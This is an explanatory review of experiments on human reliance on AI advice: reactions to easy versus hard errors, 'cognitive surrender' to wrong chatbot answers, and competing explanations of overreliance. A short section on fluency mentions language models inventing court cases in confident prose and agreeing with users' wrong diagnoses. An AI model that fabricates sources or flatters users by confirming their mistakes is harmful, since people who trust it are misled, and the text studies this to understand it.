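### Errors on easy and hard tasks

If people expect AI to find the same tasks hard that humans do, they should be put off more when it fails an easy task than when it fails a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with money at stake. In the study, 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to more complicated ones with branches. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complicated.

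Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them $0.50 if the tool produced the right diagram. They bought this chance at a randomly drawn price if that price was no higher than their bid, so they had a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams, after which they averaged $0.23, and errors on hard ones, after which they averaged $0.25 (p = 0.16). The researchers had predicted otherwise, partly on the basis of Dreyfuss and Raux's work.

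A small effect on bids is still possible. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one cent in the opposite direction to three cents in the predicted direction, and two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents. Participants' general opinion of how useful AI is fell more after easy errors (p = 0.036). As in several comparisons of AI and human advisers, the effect was clearer in people's stated opinions than in their behavior.

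The effect on bids may also depend on how much people know about AI. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five easy errors led to significantly lower bids than five hard ones. This difference did not appear among people who followed AI more closely, who may already have learned that AI can fail at simple things. Anthis and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs testing again.

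The bids also suggest that people respond too weakly to an AI's record. The tool's success rate fell from 90% with one error to 50% with five. If participants expected the same rate when they used it, the value of a chance to win $0.50 fell from 45 cents to 25, but bids fell by only 6 cents. The main result here was underreliance, because people who had seen the tool make only one error bid far less than it seemed to be worth. But their success also depended on how well they could describe a diagram to the tool, so the low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own ability.

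These results probably conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux's partly because these participants had much better information. They saw ten attempts and then a summary that included the percentage of errors, while participants in the mathematics experiment saw a single answer before revising their prediction. People who know an AI's error rate have less need to guess its ability from one impressive success or one silly mistake. Chatbot users rarely know the error rate for their own questions, so they may behave more like the participants in the mathematics experiment.

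## Other explanations of why people overrely on AI

People who don't know a chatbot's error rate may trust it too much because other AI systems have worked well for them. But other explanations apply even to someone who has never used another AI. People may expect machines to be near-perfect, find an AI easier to ask than a person, or want to avoid the work of checking. An AI may also write so well that its errors are hard to notice, or be right so often that following its advice is sensible.

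### How readily people follow a chatbot's wrong answers

Two sets of experiments from 2026 help compare these explanations because the researchers had a chatbot give wrong answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

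In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

Participants consulted the chatbot on about half the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates how often the chatbot misled them, because people working alone also got more than half of these problems wrong. Accuracy on these problems fell from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% with it, which is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, then in about 27% of consultations on these problems, its wrong answer led them to miss a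 problem they would otherwise have got right.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out one's own. The term doesn't explain why people do this. People who reported more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers, but they rated their trust after the task, and the researchers didn't ask why they trusted AI.

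In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that a language model was unlikely to know, and their chatbot got almost every question wrong. Participants could always say they didn't know. In one of the five experiments, they did so for 44% of the questions without the chatbot and 3% with it.

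The chatbot led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have left blank. It also lowered the share of right answers, from 27.5% to 9.2% among people with no money at stake, so many people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

In the same experiment, other participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They consulted the chatbot for an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4, and answered correctly 17% of the time, compared with 10%. But people paid the same way but without the chatbot answered correctly 33% of the time.

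Neither paper included a human adviser. A friend who named the wrong colour just as firmly might have misled as many people.

### Near-perfect machines

One long-standing explanation is that people expect machines to make almost no mistakes, an expectation researchers call the perfect automation schema, and so see little reason to look for any. Dzindolet and colleagues used this schema to explain why students said they favoured an automated aid over a human one but in practice were more likely to underuse the automated aid. Madhavan and Wiegmann's review, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007), concluded that people trust machines for different reasons than they trust other people.

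The explanation predicts that people will overrely on AI at first, then lose trust sharply after an error. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 90% chance that a machine works perfectly and a 10% chance that it is broken and right only half the time. They expect it to be right 95% of the time. A single mistake shows that the machine doesn't work perfectly, so their expectation drops to 50%. If they also expect a colleague to be right 95% of the time, because they assume everyone makes occasional mistakes, one mistake will hardly change that expectation.

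Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes an experiment by Andrew Prahl and a colleague that fits the second half of this prediction. Participants did 14 scheduling tasks with advice from either a computer or a human, and received bad advice after the seventh. Their use of the computer's advice fell from 70% to less than 45%, while their use of the human's fell by about 5%.

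However, they had reported equal trust in both advisers at the start, so they may not have expected more of the computer. Another belief could explain why they reacted more strongly to its error. Dai and colleagues, for example, suggest that people think AI doesn't learn from its mistakes.

Other evidence is also mixed, as Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note when describing a study with a simulated X-ray task. In Zhou and colleagues' review, people rated artificial partners as less competent than equally good humans. The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment also thought the AI was less able than a colleague, so neither group seems to have expected the AI to be perfect.

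Shaw and Nave's third experiment is also evidence against the idea that one visible error destroys trust. Some participants learned after each problem whether their answer was right, and the chatbot was wrong about half the time. When they consulted it, they still followed 58% of its wrong answers. But people who had lost trust may have stopped consulting it, and this figure would not include them.

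The explanation is most plausible when an AI is new and people haven't noticed its mistakes yet. With a chatbot, this period could last a long time, because many users never find out which answers were wrong.

### Computers as social actors

According to a competing view, people treat computers as social actors. When a machine talks or responds to them, they apply habits they learned with other people, such as attributing a personality or a gender to it. If so, they would follow an AI's wrong advice about as often as a person's, and forgive it about as easily.

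Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, compared the two views in a version of the trust game. Each of 44 participants had $50 and lent some of it, over five rounds, to a partner who collected boxes in a virtual maze. The partner appeared to be either a human or a small humanoid robot, but participants were watching recordings of both. In the third and fourth rounds, the partner either played badly, collected boxes that earned money only for the partner, or returned less than promised. Participants got the same amount back in each case.

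The researchers expected bad play to damage trust in the robot more than trust in the human, because people would have expected greater skill from a machine. They found no such difference, which favours the social view. But each of the six combinations of partner and bad behaviour had only about seven participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a large difference. Participants also lent more to the robot than to the human as the game went on, which the social view doesn't predict.

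The social view can explain why people overrely on AI at all, since they also overrely on one another. It also fits the many experiments in which labeling a teammate as an AI or a human made no difference, but it can't explain those in which people accepted more mistakes from an AI than from a human.

### Asking an AI is easy

People may depend on AI because it is available and private, even if they trust it less than a person. For example, a student who is stuck at two in the morning would hesitate to call a teaching assistant but can ask a chatbot without being judged.

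Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, an interview study of eight computer science graduate students. In sessions of 60 to 75 minutes, the students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering topics, one from a human and one from an AI. Some of the explanations contained errors. The students first saw them without labels, then with correct labels in one round and swapped labels in another.

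The students said they trusted human experts more, because teaching assistants know the subject and where students struggle. Yet they consulted these experts less, because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They used AI more, even though they knew that it invents things and makes mathematical errors. One said of AI's answers, "I can check it privately without anyone judging me", and admitted to using it more than was probably wise.

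Eight students from one field can't show how common this is. The researchers also relied on the students' own accounts of how they got help with their courses, rather than observing it. Above all, students can consult an AI often without accepting its mistakes. The student who checked answers privately may have caught many of them.

Even so, ease of access could lead people to accept more mistakes from AI without making them less critical of it. Suppose a student asks a chatbot 50 questions a month and a teaching assistant five. If each is wrong one time in ten and the student never notices, the student will accept five wrong answers a month from the chatbot and one every two months from the assistant.

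Source-label experiments can't detect overreliance that comes from consulting AI more often, because the experimenter decides how much advice everyone gets. The physicians in Gaube and colleagues' experiment could follow an AI and a radiologist equally often in the study, yet accept more of an AI's mistakes at work because they consult it more. In an account of Shaw and Nave's research, Wharton Executive Education (2026) similarly describes what is new about chatbots as the option "to defer thinking entirely, on any question, at any moment".

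### Checking takes effort

People may accept an AI's answer without checking it if checking would take as long as doing the task themselves.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so participants had little to gain on average by deferring to the AI.

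Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The researchers varied the size of the maze, the form of the route and the reward:

- **Size:** People who saw only the suggestion accepted more mistakes in medium mazes than in small ones.
- **Highlighted routes:** A line drawn on the maze reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones.
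- **Written routes:** Directions such as "left, up, right" took more work to follow, and people who got them accepted more mistakes than people who saw a line.
- **Obvious errors:** When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted the AI's mistakes, though only 15 people saw this version.
- **Reward:** People accepted fewer mistakes when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

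In the fifth experiment, people also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

The comparison between drawn and written routes is the best evidence for the effort explanation. Both contained the same information, and the AI was right equally often, but the drawn routes were much easier to check. The effect of maze size is harder to interpret. People probably do worse on their own in larger mazes, which would give them a good reason to rely on the AI more, regardless of the effort of checking.

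Shaw and Nave's results give the explanation mixed support. Participants who were offered a bonus and told after each problem whether they were right rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants who had neither the bonus nor the feedback. The bonus may have made checking seem worthwhile, but people could also have learned from the feedback that the chatbot was unreliable.

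In another experiment, participants followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers with a limit of 30 seconds per problem and 75% without it, even though the limit should have made checking harder. Some people may have run out of time before they could enter the chatbot's answer, which would hide an increase in overreliance.

The effort of checking alone doesn't explain why people would overrely on AI more than on human teammates, since a colleague's route through a maze would take just as long to check. It also doesn't explain why teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them, since they had the same checklist whether or not the marks were labelled as an AI's.

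### Fluent, confident and agreeable answers

People often judge how much someone knows by how they talk. A person who is guessing tends to hesitate or stay vague, which warns the listener to be careful. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models can present invented facts in the same fluent, confident style as true ones. The models can also imitate expert writing, with citations and a clear structure.

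One of their examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had invented. An invented case can have a plausible name, court and date, so the lawyers would have had to look the cases up to find out they weren't real. Fluent text therefore takes more effort to check, because readers can't tell which claims need checking.

Models also tend to agree with their users. If someone describes a symptom and suggests the wrong diagnosis, a chatbot may confirm it. The user might then mistake this agreement for an independent second opinion.

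*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026) tested a related effect with 462 working adults. Participants made six judgements comparing populations, and each time the AI recommended the option they had not chosen. The AI gave some participants only its recommendation, while for others it also acknowledged their point of view and called their choice understandable.

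The AI's understanding manner made its advice more influential whether or not the advice was good. It raised the odds that people would abandon a right answer for a wrong one by about 51%, and the odds that they would correct a wrong answer by 80%. The difference between these increases could be chance (p = 0.289). If 30% of people would normally change their answer in either situation, the understanding manner would raise that to about 39% for the harmful change and 44% for the helpful one.

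The friendlier messages were also more personal and more detailed, so the experiment can't show which feature mattered. It also tested an AI that disagreed considerately, not the more worrying case of an AI endorsing a user's mistake. The experiment included no human adviser, and a tactful colleague might have had the same effect.

This explanation can account for differences between AI and human advice in everyday life, where the wording usually differs too. It may explain why the language model in Jones and colleagues' study persuaded more people than the human advisers did, since its messages were much longer. But it cannot explain a difference between two labels on identical advice, such as the one Glickman and Sharot found. People can also go wrong without a long, polished argument. Marcoccia and colleagues instructed their chatbot to answer briefly, and people still followed it.

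### When following an AI is reasonable

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy, and their own results illustrate this. Participants with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of problems when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If they would use it in the same way however often it was right, their overall accuracy should be:

accuracy = q × 71.0% + (1 − q) × 31.5%

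Here q is the share of problems the chatbot gets right.

| Chatbot's accuracy | People's accuracy with the chatbot | People's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 46% | 46% |
| 50% | 51% | 46% |
| 90% | 67% | 46% |
| 99% | 71% | 46% |

Access to the chatbot helps if it is right more than about 36% of the time. In the experiment, it was right about half the time, so participants did slightly better with it overall, even though they followed four-fifths of its wrong answers when they consulted it.

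Leaving answers unchecked can also be reasonable. Suppose checking an AI's answer takes two minutes and always reveals and corrects any mistake, while an unnoticed mistake wastes ten minutes. The table shows how much time a user would lose over 100 answers.

| AI's accuracy | Time lost by checking everything | Time lost by checking nothing | Mistakes accepted under the better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
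| 70% | 200 minutes | 300 minutes | 0 of 30 |
| 90% | 200 minutes | 100 minutes | 10 of 10 |
| 98% | 200 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 of 2 |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, a sensible user stops checking its answers and goes from accepting none of its mistakes to accepting all of them. An experimenter who measured overreliance as the share of wrong answers accepted would record a rise from 0% to 100%, although the user now loses half as much time as before. At 98% accuracy, the share is still 100%, but the user accepts only two mistakes per 100 answers.

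This policy is sound only when mistakes do little harm. If each mistake wasted ten hours, checking 100 answers from the AI that is right 98% of the time would take 200 minutes and save 1,200. A lawyer should therefore look up every case in a brief, even if the AI rarely invents one.

Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study may have been delegating sensibly when they gave the chatbot's answers. They stood to win 10 cents for a right answer and lose 10 cents for a wrong one, so anyone who thought the chatbot was more likely to be right than wrong would expect to earn more by giving its answer than by saying they didn't know. Marcoccia and colleagues reject this explanation because the chatbot was almost always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that in advance.

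Their belief may also have been reasonable for other chatbots. When the researchers put the same questions to stronger models, including GPT-5.5, all of them failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone used to such models might sensibly expect a good answer from an unnamed chatbot, and would be wrong only because this one was much weaker. Reasonable reliance and trust transfer would then be two parts of the same explanation, because experience with other AI systems would lead people to expect good answers, which would make it sensible not to check.

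Reasonable reliance doesn't explain every case. The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study had a checklist and didn't need to rely on the AI's mark. Reasonable reliance would also lead to more overreliance on AI than on people only if people expected the AI to be more accurate.

### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations may be true at once, and the results of most experiments fit more than one. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to change one feature of the advice and keep the rest the same. The table gives each explanation's main prediction for four such changes.

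| Explanation | The label changes from human to AI | A different AI gives the same advice | Checking becomes easier | The adviser makes visible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust transfer | More overreliance among people with good experience of other AI systems | Little change at first | No particular change | Trust falls slowly, and trust in other AI systems falls too |
| Near-perfect machines | More overreliance until the first visible error | Little change | People find errors sooner and then lose trust | Trust falls more sharply than it would for a human |
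| Computers as social actors | Little change | Change if the new AI seems to have a different personality | Same effect as with a human adviser | Trust falls as much as it would for a human |
| Ease and social cost | No change once people have the advice | People use whichever AI is easiest to reach | Little change in how often people ask | People may keep asking despite lower trust |
| Effort of checking | No change | No change if the advice is equally easy to check | Less overreliance | More checking if it now seems worth the effort |
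| Fluency and agreeableness | No change if the wording is the same | No change if the wording is the same | Less overreliance, because style hides fewer errors | Later errors remain hard to notice |
| Reasonable reliance | More overreliance only if people expect the AI to be more accurate | Change if people expect the new AI to be more or less accurate | Less overreliance, because checking is worthwhile more often | Reliance falls in line with the record |
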